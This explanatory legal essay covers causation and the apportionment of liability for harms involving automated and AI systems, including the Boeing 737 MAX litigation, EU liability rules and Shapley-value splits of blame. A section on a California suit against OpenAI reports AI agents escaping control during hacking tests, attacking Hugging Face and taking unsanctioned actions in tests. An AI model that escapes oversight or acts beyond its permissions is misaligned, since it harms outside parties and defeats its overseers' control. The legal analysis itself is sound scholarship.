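The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which often persuade courts but don't bind them. In its Third Restatement of Torts, the Institute prefers the term "scope of liability" to "proximate cause" and limits liability to harms resulting from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The toe would not have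 broken if the hunter had kept the gun. But giving a child a loaded gun is careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

Many US courts ask instead whether the harm was foreseeable. The two tests usually give the same result, because conduct is careless only if it creates a danger that a sensible person would see. The answer under the foreseeability test depends on how precisely the court describes the harm. Suppose a company deploys automated trucks without testing them in fog, and one of them hits an escaped horse on a foggy night. The company could foresee a collision in fog but not an escaped horse. American judges usually require only that the defendant could foresee the general type of harm, so the company would probably be liable.

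The Third Restatement treats later human acts and forces of nature in the same way. If a hospital leaves its drug cupboard unlocked and a thief steals drugs and sells them to someone who overdoses, the theft does not protect the hospital from liability, because preventing theft is the reason for locking the cupboard. A later act breaks the chain of causation when it causes a harm outside the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

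### "Substantial factor" and Burrage

Some American courts have used the phrase "substantial factor" to decide whether something was a cause at all, especially where the but-for test fails, as it does when two fires reach a house together. Others have used it to exclude causes that are too remote. The Third Restatement dropped the phrase, partly because a juror could take it as permission to skip the but-for test or as a demand for an unusually large cause. It has a separate rule for cases like the fires, which counts each fire as a cause if it would have burned the house down by itself.

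In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court interpreted a federal law that set a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" a drug the defendant sold. Joshua Banka had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Medical experts testified that the heroin contributed to his death, but they could not say that he would have lived without it. The prosecution argued that a contribution was enough. The court disagreed and required but-for causation, at least where the drug would not have killed the person by itself. It did not decide whether the death also had to be foreseeable.

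The court pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser test. California's SB 53 uses similar wording, "materially contribute", so evidence of a model's role might meet SB 53's causal test even if it would be too weak under a statute that says "results from".

### A German comparison

German civil courts also begin with the but-for test. They then ask whether the conduct was an "adequate" cause, meaning that it made this kind of harm generally more likely and did not cause it only through a very unusual combination of circumstances. They also ask whether the rule the defendant broke was meant to prevent this harm, a question close to the Restatement's test.

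The larger difference is in the standard of proof. A German judge must be convinced that the wrong caused the injury, which Germany's highest civil court has described as a degree of certainty that silences doubt without removing it completely. A claimant who shows a 60% probability of causation should win in an American civil court but would normally lose in Germany. German judges accept a lower standard when they decide how much further loss followed from the injury.

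### From a deceived regulator to 346 deaths

In the criminal case against Boeing, an American judge had to trace two air crashes back to a deception about paperwork. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA, and on the same day agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay, among other things, a $243.6 million penalty and $500 million into a fund for the families of the dead.

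Prosecutors had not consulted the families because they considered the FAA the only victim. The families replied that they represented "crime victims" under a federal law that gives victims a right to be heard. To qualify, they had to show that the crime had "directly and proximately harmed" the people on board. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, heard evidence on this in August 2022 and ruled for the families that October in his *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022).

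The crime concerned pilot training, not the design of MCAS. Boeing first designed the software to work only in a sharp, high-speed turn that airline pilots would never make. After June 2015 it let MCAS operate at speeds as low as Mach 0.2, about 150 miles an hour at sea level, so the software could activate around takeoff and landing. According to the Justice Department, two of Boeing's chief technical pilots hid the change from the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need to move to a new model. Boeing wanted the group to approve "Level B" training, which pilots could finish on a tablet in a matter of hours. One of the two estimated that a higher level could cost Boeing and its customers tens of millions of dollars.

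O'Connor's reasoning has four steps:

1. If Boeing had disclosed the change, the FAA group would have required Level D training, which uses a flight simulator, and would have kept MCAS in its published report.
2. Regulators and airlines in Indonesia and Ethiopia would have followed the FAA.
3. The pilots of both flights would therefore have known about MCAS and practiced responding to it.
4. With that training, they would have switched off the electric trim in time and landed safely.

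Two expert witnesses supported the first step, and O'Connor noted that the FAA did require simulator training once it had the full facts. Testimony about industry practice supported the second step, as did a message in which Boeing acknowledged that "most countries defer to what the FAA does". Boeing had also told Ethiopian Airlines in 2014 that its pilots would need nothing above Level B. The evidence for the last step came mainly from Vickie Norton, one of the experts and a pilot who had trained for recovery from a false MCAS activation.

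The families needed to show only that all this was more likely than not. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Rules that the Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Victims' Families Represent*, a blog post by their lead lawyer, points out that neither the Justice Department nor Boeing offered any evidence against the families' experts. An accident investigator would have looked for contrary evidence anyway, but a judge normally relies on the two sides to produce it.

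Some of the steps are much stronger than others. The second is hard to doubt. The first relies partly on a decision the FAA made after two crashes, when it had far more reason to be strict than it would have had in 2017. The fourth is uncertain for Ethiopian 302, whose crew used the cutout switches, but too late and without first trimming the nose back up. Simulator practice would probably have taught them to trim first. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 41% chance of being true, which is too low for a civil finding. At 85%, it would be 52%. O'Connor did not combine the steps in this way.

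O'Connor also took the fraud as given because Boeing had admitted it. Seven months earlier, a jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots, of related fraud charges. The acquittal is a reason to be careful about treating the ruling as a full account of what happened inside Boeing, though it did not undo the company's admission.

### The objections

The Justice Department, which had brought the charge, argued against the causal link. It first pointed to the badly installed sensor and the unresolved maintenance problems on the Lion Air aircraft. O'Connor replied that events often have several causes, so a faulty sensor could be a but-for cause without ruling out the others. He then wrote that MCAS was "also a direct cause", which is true, but the families had to connect the crash to the deception. A better answer, based on the Restatement, is that a failed sensor is one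 of the risks that make it wrong to deceive a regulator about training, because airlines train pilots partly to cope with equipment failures.

The department's second argument, which concerned only the Ethiopian crash, was harder to answer. The department said that after the Lion Air crash the whole aviation community knew about MCAS, and the FAA had issued an emergency directive explaining how to deactivate it. O'Connor found no proof that pilots had everything they needed by then, and noted that Boeing employees were still misleading the FAA about what they had known. These findings rebut the claim that the first crash replaced Boeing's deception as the cause of the second, but they don't settle how much more the pilots would have learned from a simulator than from the directive, which is again the question at the fourth step.

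Its third argument was that Boeing's employees knew too little about how MCAS would behave at low speed to foresee a crash. O'Connor held that they needed to foresee only a general danger, and that anyone could see that poorly trained pilots might crash. He also asked whether the link between the deception and the deaths was so weak that the deaths were a "mere fortuity". They clearly weren't, but deaths in a different accident might have been. Suppose honest disclosure would have delayed the aircraft by a year, and lightning set fire to one that Boeing delivered on time. The deception would be a but-for cause of the fire, but the fire would have nothing to do with what pilots knew.

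Boeing disputed the legal conclusions and, like the department, denied that the dead were victims of this crime. It also argued that O'Connor had no power to change the agreement, and he later accepted that argument.

### How the prosecution ended

In February 2023 O'Connor held that the department had violated the families' rights through a legal error, but that he lacked authority to revise the agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's timeline of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program against fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement under which Boeing would not be prosecuted.

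O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He did not think dropping it served the public interest, but he found that the government had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, according to Fortune (2025).

Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to undo the dismissal. The court refused on March 31, 2026, holding in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that the department had treated the families fairly and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported in May that the court would not rehear the case.

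In its summary of the facts, the Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS, whereas Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors for the first crash. The court's single explanation makes sense in a fraud case, because pilot training connects Boeing's lie to the deaths, but the investigators' list explains more about why the aircraft crashed. No jury ever considered whether Boeing's crime had killed anyone, and the outcome of the appeal did not depend on the answer.

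### Accepting responsibility for one cause among many

In the civil lawsuits over Ethiopian 302, Boeing stopped contesting causation. In a November 2021 agreement with the victims' families, it accepted full responsibility for compensating them and admitted that it had produced an airplane with an unsafe condition that was "a proximate cause" of their losses. The families gave up punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

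Juries have therefore had to decide only how much Boeing owes. In federal court in Illinois, they awarded $28.45 million in November 2025, then $49.5 million and $29 million in 2026. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes the third case, brought by the family of a former United Nations executive, as potentially the most "evidence-packed" so far. The awards measure harms such as lost income, suffering and grief, so a larger award does not mean that Boeing contributed more to that passenger's death.

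Boeing's admission is compatible with the French and American investigators' view that the crew's mistakes contributed. Boeing admitted to "a" proximate cause, not the only one, and the law often lets a claimant recover everything from one of several parties who caused a harm. Boeing also had reasons to accept responsibility that were unrelated to the evidence about the pilots, since a trial over fault could have exposed it to punitive damages and weeks of testimony from its own staff. The admission is good evidence that the design was unsafe, which investigators had already established, but weak evidence about whether a better-prepared crew would have survived.

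### Proof when nobody can see inside the system

The families had Boeing's written admissions and software whose rules engineers could read. Someone hurt by a learned system may have neither. The claimant normally has to prove both fault and causation, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. The developer or operator usually holds the logs, the test results and the model itself, and may be the only party able to run a replay.

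An exception covers accidents that are evidence of carelessness. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upstairs window onto a man in the street. The injured man could not say what the merchant's workers had done wrong. The court let the case proceed anyway, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, and the merchant was in a better position to explain what had happened. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Under the Third Restatement, a jury may infer negligence if the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because people in the defendant's position have been negligent.

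The inference depends on how often careful people have the same accident. Suppose nine in ten makers of warehouse robots are careful, and their robots injure one person every million hours. The rest are careless, and their robots injure ten. If every maker's robots run for the same number of hours, careless makers account for 10 of every 19 injuries, or 53%. A claimant who knew only that a robot had hurt her could show that its maker was probably careless. However, one of those ten injuries would have happened even with proper care. Carelessness therefore caused only 9 of the 19, or 47%, and a strict judge could still reject the claim for lack of causation.

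Nobody has figures like these for most AI systems. Jurors can rely on their experience with barrels, but few know how often a carefully trained agent deletes the wrong files. The barrel also had one obvious owner, whereas one firm may build an AI model, another may build a product on it, and a third may buy the product and write its instructions. Even when an accident makes it plain that somebody was careless, it may not be clear which firm it was.

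American claimants can demand documents from the other side before trial. Courts in much of Europe have had weaker powers to order such disclosure, and the European Union has tried to fix this with new legislation.

### The EU's new rules on evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

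A claimant who has shown that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand, which matters when the evidence is a set of model weights or a million lines of logs.

The court must then presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

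| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
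| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a fatal overdose and the manufacturer ignores an order to hand over the dosing records. The court presumes that the pump was defective. Because death from too much insulin is typical of a dosing defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the death. The burden of proof is now on the manufacturer, which can still win by proving, for example, that the patient had injected a second dose by hand.

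The last row of the table matters most for opaque systems, but it is also the least clear because the directive doesn't define "likely". If it means a probability above 50%, the presumption adds little in countries whose courts already accept that level of proof, but it would help claimants a great deal in Germany, where courts require more. The families of the 300 patients who died under the hospital queueing system would probably still fail, because on the simple count the chance that the system was responsible for any one death was only a third.

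The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for business, and the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim, so it would have helped the family of an airline passenger. Knight Capital could not have claimed, both because it was a company and because the directive does not cover trading losses. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

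Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the rules into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, because directives bind governments. The old rules will still apply to older products, so both systems will operate for years.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault, including those against operators who had not made the product. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. Under its main presumption, if a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the AI's output had led to the damage, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the output, provided it was reasonably likely to have influenced it. The link between breach and output is the hardest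 step to prove with a learned system, because it requires knowing what the model would have done after better training or under better supervision. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. Claimants who rely on fault must now use each country's ordinary rules.

### Whether an agent's own act can break the chain

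On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which the company had not told its agents to carry out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately without the safeguards it puts on public versions. The complaint also says that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

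The state also relies on a pattern of incidents. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The dates of the incidents matter more to foreseeability than their number. Ten escapes before July would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, while escapes after the attack could show only that the danger continued.

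Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the company also points to its published technical report, a separate independent report and stronger safeguards. Those measures are relevant to whether a court should order further changes, but they came after the attack and can't show what was foreseeable before it. The point about other labs may even help California, because if every major lab knows that agents sometimes escape control, it is harder to argue that nobody could have expected an escape. OpenAI would have a better defense to the charge of carelessness if it could show that its precautions were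 as good as those of other labs.

OpenAI has also called the break-in "unprecedented", and much about it was. Few people would have predicted how the agents coordinated or why they attacked. But under the rule O'Connor applied to Boeing, OpenAI would only have had to foresee that agents skilled at hacking, with their safeguards removed, might attack outsiders if they reached the internet. The complaint notes that OpenAI had itself warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such general warnings are weaker evidence than the missed signs, and a court that relied heavily on them would give companies a reason to stop giving them.

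OpenAI could instead argue that the agents' decision to attack was an independent act, like the Buffalo gunman's. Hart and Honoré thought that a free, deliberate human act intended to cause harm normally breaks the chain of causation, and some agents do plan an attack in detail. But courts treat a person's choice this way largely because they can hold that person responsible instead. They can't punish an agent or collect damages from it. If planning by the software were enough to break the chain, developers would also gain more protection from liability as their systems became more capable, even if they took no more care.

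Under the Third Restatement, courts don't have to decide whether an agent is more like a person or a storm, because the same test applies to both. The main reason to isolate agents during a hacking test is the danger that they will attack someone. An attack is therefore one of the risks of failing to isolate them, just as theft is one of the risks of leaving a hospital's drug cupboard open. The preamble to the EU's product directive similarly states that manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm the behavior causes.

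Replays could help show whether an attack was foreseeable. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about 21% of runs. A developer that had seen such a rate before releasing a model could hardly call the next attack unforeseeable, even if it could not predict which run would go wrong. Not knowing the rate might not excuse a developer that had never run the tests, because courts ask what a careful company would have found out.

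Some unplanned acts would still be too remote. Suppose an agent escapes from a hacking test, attacks nobody, and posts bad advice about mushrooms on a gardening forum. A reader follows the advice and is poisoned. The poor isolation was a but-for cause of the poisoning, but bad advice about mushrooms is not what makes it dangerous to let a hacking agent loose. This limit is hard to draw for a general-purpose agent, because the same model can hack, give advice and spend money, and a developer might be expected to guard against all three.

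*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as rejecting the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". His lawsuit may not produce a ruling on the point. It relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance. It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but does not claim for Hugging Face's own losses. Like the SEC in the Knight case, the state could prove that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without proving that better ones would have stopped the attack. The nuisance claim requires a closer link between the company's conduct and a danger to the public, but that danger could include future attacks as well as the one in July. A damages suit by an organization the agents had attacked would raise the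 question of the broken chain more directly.

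## Dividing responsibility among the system, its makers, its operators and conditions

When a court finds that several parties' wrongs were closely enough connected to a harm to make them liable, it still has to decide how much each party pays. The but-for test can't determine these shares, as the Knight case showed. Mathematicians, philosophers and courts have proposed rules for dividing a loss, and these rules can divide the same loss very differently.

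### One flood, three failures

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. A software company developed the system, a water company runs the dam and employs an operator to watch the gates, and an engineering firm installed the gates. During heavy rain, the system misreads the level of the lake and opens the gates too far. The operator isn't paying attention, and the engineering firm never fitted an automatic limit on how far the gates can open. The flood does $100 million of damage to farms downstream.

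| What goes wrong | Damage ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Software fault only | 10 |
| Software fault and inattentive operator | 30 |
| Software fault and no limit | 50 |
| All three | 100 |
| Anything without the software fault | 0 |

The software fault alone caused $10 million of the damage. Another $20 million required both the fault and the inattentive operator, $40 million required the fault and the missing limit, and $30 million required all three. Correct software would therefore have saved $100 million, an attentive operator $50 million and a limit $70 million. These savings total $220 million because most of the damage required more than one failure and is counted once for each. The $30 million, for example, is counted three times because preventing any one failure would have avoided it.

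Adding the failures one at a time avoids the double counting, but the shares then depend on the order. Adding the software first, then the operator, then the missing limit gives them shares of 10, 20 and 70. Swapping the last two gives the operator 50 and the missing limit 40. Chronological order doesn't solve the problem, because the engineering firm left out the limit years earlier. Its failure would come first and get a share of zero, since a missing limit does no damage until something opens the gates too far.

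### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. As *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains, each member's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could join. The same method works for damage:

| Order | Software fault | Inattentive operator | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, operator, limit | 10 | 20 | 70 |
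| Fault, limit, operator | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Operator, fault, limit | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Operator, limit, fault | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit, fault, operator | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Limit, operator, fault | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **20** | **30** |

The columns add up to 300, 120 and 180, and dividing by six gives averages of 50, 20 and 30. A quicker way to get the same result is to split each part of the damage equally among the failures that were required to cause it. The software fault is assigned all of the first $10 million, half of the $20 million, half of the $40 million and a third of the $30 million, for a total of $50 million.

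Shapley showed that only his method of dividing a loss among contributing factors meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total loss, factors that contribute equally must get equal shares, a factor that never makes a difference must get nothing, and a factor's shares of two separate losses must add up to its share of the combined loss.

The method needs an estimate of the damage for every combination of factors, including many that never happened. Three factors have eight combinations, and the nine that Indonesia's investigators listed for the Lion Air crash have 512. If all nine had been necessary for the crash, each would get one ninth, however serious or trivial it was.

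The shares also depend on how one divides the factors. Suppose two engineering firms worked on the gates and either could have fitted the limit. The missing limit then counts as two failures, and the damage that depended on it required both. For the same flood, the software's share falls from 50 to about 41, and the two firms together owe about 42 instead of 30.

For AI agents, an investigator could estimate some of the missing numbers by replaying the system under each combination of conditions and averaging the simulated damage. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses several recent attempts to use Shapley values to divide responsibility among agents.

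### Degrees of responsibility and partial liability

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. The measure uses an early version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows such imagined changes.

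All three failures at the dam have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the full $100 million in damage, since preventing any of them would have reduced it. Two of these degrees change if we ask why the damage reached at least $30 million, perhaps because water enters a village at that point. The software fault still has a degree of 1. The operator's inattention has a degree of 1/2, because an attentive operator alone would not have kept the damage below $30 million, but would have if the gates had also had a limit. The missing limit has a degree of 1/2 for the same reason.

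These degrees don't add up to 1, so a court couldn't use them directly as percentages. They seem to capture part of how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted people's judgments about members of a group better than a simple but-for model did.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the engineering firm had good reason to think there was a 5% chance that the other two failures would coincide, its degree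 of blame for the full loss would be 0.05. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and their alternatives, so the measure can't show whether the firm should have spent the money on a limit.

The philosopher Kaiserman (2017) argues in *Partial Liability* that a defendant should owe compensation only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. In his example, a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash is 90% with the drunkenness and 20% with the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, and the rain 18%. The driver would owe 82% of the loss, whereas courts would normally make the driver pay all of it.

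The formula suits two factors that could each have caused the harm alone, but it works less well for the dam. If it were applied to amounts of damage instead of probabilities, it would assign 100% of the responsibility to the software fault, because the other two failures would have caused no damage by themselves. The water company and the engineering firm would owe nothing, although their failures increased the flood damage from $10 million to $100 million.

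### How courts divide a loss

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage that depends largely on how badly it behaved. When California's Supreme Court adopted this approach in 1975, its opinion first referred to dividing damages by "causal responsibility", but the court then changed those words to "respective fault".

A jury's division of fault can differ a lot from the Shapley values. Suppose the software company tested its system thoroughly but missed a very rare error, the operator was asleep, and the engineering firm left out the limit to save money after its own staff had warned against it. A jury might assign 10% of the fault to the software company, 40% to the water company and 50% to the engineering firm, even though the software error has the largest Shapley value.

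If the engineering firm is bankrupt, who pays its share depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the farmers recover $50 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole $100 million from the software company, which can then ask the water company for its part. Some courts divide the missing share among the remaining defendants in proportion to their own shares. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, where this raised shares of 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%, as it would for the software company and the water company here. Many states compromise by imposing joint and several liability only on defendants whose fault passes a threshold, often 50% or 51%.

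Without joint and several liability, the farmers would bear any share of the damages that couldn't be collected from another defendant. The rule seems harsh on a company that was 10% at fault, but the farmers did nothing wrong. It is harder to justify for damage that a defendant didn't help to cause. An attentive operator would have prevented only $50 million of the flood damage, so the water company has a good argument that it can't owe more than that.

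Under the Third Restatement, a court first divides the damage by causation where it can, then divides any damage that several parties caused together according to their responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that this corresponds to a weighted Shapley value, which splits each jointly caused part in proportion to the parties' weights. With the jury's percentages as weights, the software company owes all of the first $10 million, a fifth of the $20 million that also depended on the operator, a sixth of the $40 million that depended on the missing limit, and a tenth of the last $30 million. In total, the software company owes about $24 million, the water company $28 million and the engineering firm about $48 million.

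*How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) calls a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. This test rules out charging the water company more than 50, but it allows the software company's share to be anything from 10 to 100. Most of the decision therefore still depends on the court's view of how badly each party behaved.

### The software's own share

A jury may want to blame the software itself, which has no money and isn't deterred by damages. To test what happens to that blame, Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans two scenarios each about harm involving generative AI, such as an AI agent deleting a company's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault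 and asked for a new division.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault, which would not have happened if the deploying company had simply taken over the AI's share. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because removing one party makes every remaining percentage larger. Even after allowing for that, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers. One participant had given the victim 10% and the AI 15%, and then raised the victim to 25%. On a $100,000 loss, that would cost the victim $15,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, even a small shift could cost a blameless victim the whole award.

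The participants decided alone and online, while real jurors hear from lawyers and deliberate. It also may not always be right for the deploying company to take the AI's share, since the researchers wrote two of the four scenarios so that the company had no causal part in the harm. But the result is a good reason not to give jurors a separate line for the AI and then rely on them to redistribute its share.

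Under existing law, an employer is responsible for an employee's share of fault as well as its own. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for holding the employer jointly and severally liable. A court could treat an AI agent's share in the same way, but it would have to choose between the developer and the operator, because an agent has no single obvious employer when one company builds it and another instructs it.

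### Whether anyone deserves the blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what they can control and foresee, but neither the developer nor the operator of a learning system can fully predict what it will do. The machine can't be responsible either, so no one would deserve the blame for some harms.

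Critics reply that people can be responsible for choosing to release or use something unpredictable, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible without knowing whom it will bite. This reply is persuasive when the developer knew roughly what could go wrong, as in a hacking test with the safeguards off, but weaker when no reasonable test would have revealed the harm. Even if nobody can be blamed for such a harm, someone can still be required to pay for it.

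Most people don't seem to notice a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which participants held AI systems morally responsible and blamed human-robot teams about as much as teams of two humans. People can blame someone who doesn't deserve it, so this result doesn't refute Matthias. It does support the philosopher John Danaher's worry that people will want to punish somebody for harm done by robots even if nobody is a suitable target.

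### Operators who absorb the blame

The human closest to a failure is often the easiest person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her cases, the operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation.

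In the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because the instruments they relied on suggested there was too much water. The Associated Press ran the headline "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident" and mentioned only at the end of the story that control rooms were often badly designed.

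In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Htin argues that people asked to watch a mostly reliable machine predictably stop paying attention, so a law requiring them to stay attentive demands something they can't reliably do.

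That affects the operator's share of responsibility at the dam. The figure of 20 compares the real operator with an attentive one. If almost anyone would stop paying attention to gates that have worked perfectly for three years, the useful comparison is with a better-designed job, perhaps one with an alarm or shorter shifts. The better design might reduce the cost of the flood by the same $50 million, but whoever designed the original job would then be responsible for the failure.

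Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing accepted full responsibility for compensating the families.

### How people blame humans and machines

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports early experiments on how people divide blame between drivers. Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver, each human or machine, shared control. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both had made a mistake, they blamed the machine less than the human. When the main driver was a machine, it got a rating of about 57 if its backup was human, but 68 if the backup was another machine that had made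 the same mistake.

Awad and colleagues worried that juries would do too little about faults in partly automated cars. Later experiments give a more mixed picture. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants rated how much the user and the AI had each caused the harm, on a 100-point scale. When the user had ordered the AI to hack bank accounts, they rated the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the AI 80 and the user 51. Adding a developer that had skipped safety tests lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged.

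*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* found a similar shift for a legal decision. As the AI's part in the decision grew, the human's perceived responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The studies are compatible if people blame whoever seems to have made the choice that mattered. In Awad and colleagues' cars, the human and the machine both failed to swerve, while the AI systems in the later studies made the choice themselves.

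How human an AI seems may also affect how much people blame it. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who perceived a mind in an AI were more likely to blame it, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no such link, but they asked participants whether they saw minds in the AI systems they used every day, not in the ones in the scenarios.

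Apart from the study by Nguyen and colleagues, these experiments mostly let participants rate each party separately, so a higher rating for the AI needn't reduce anyone else's. When a jury divides fault, a larger share for one party leaves less for the others, so the ratings are a poor guide to how much a company would pay.

### Making developers pay for everything

Courts usually ask whether a developer was negligent. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply strict liability to developers of frontier models in any US state that adopted it (*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, 2026).

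The bill covers harm from a frontier model that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage can accumulate over 12 months. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, for example because one fine-tuned another's model, they are jointly and severally liable and can recover from one another according to their causal contributions. A developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Companies and people who only deploy or use the model are exempt from the bill, but remain liable under other laws.

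If the dam's software were a frontier model and the flood disrupted critical infrastructure, the bill would make the model's developer liable to the farmers for the whole $100 million, twice the developer's Shapley value. The bill would not entitle the developer to recover any of that from the water company or the engineering firm. Because liability would be strict, the farmers would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the flood, and the bill doesn't define "caused". The bill excludes conventional software that follows fixed rules, so it would not cover MCAS or Knight's router.

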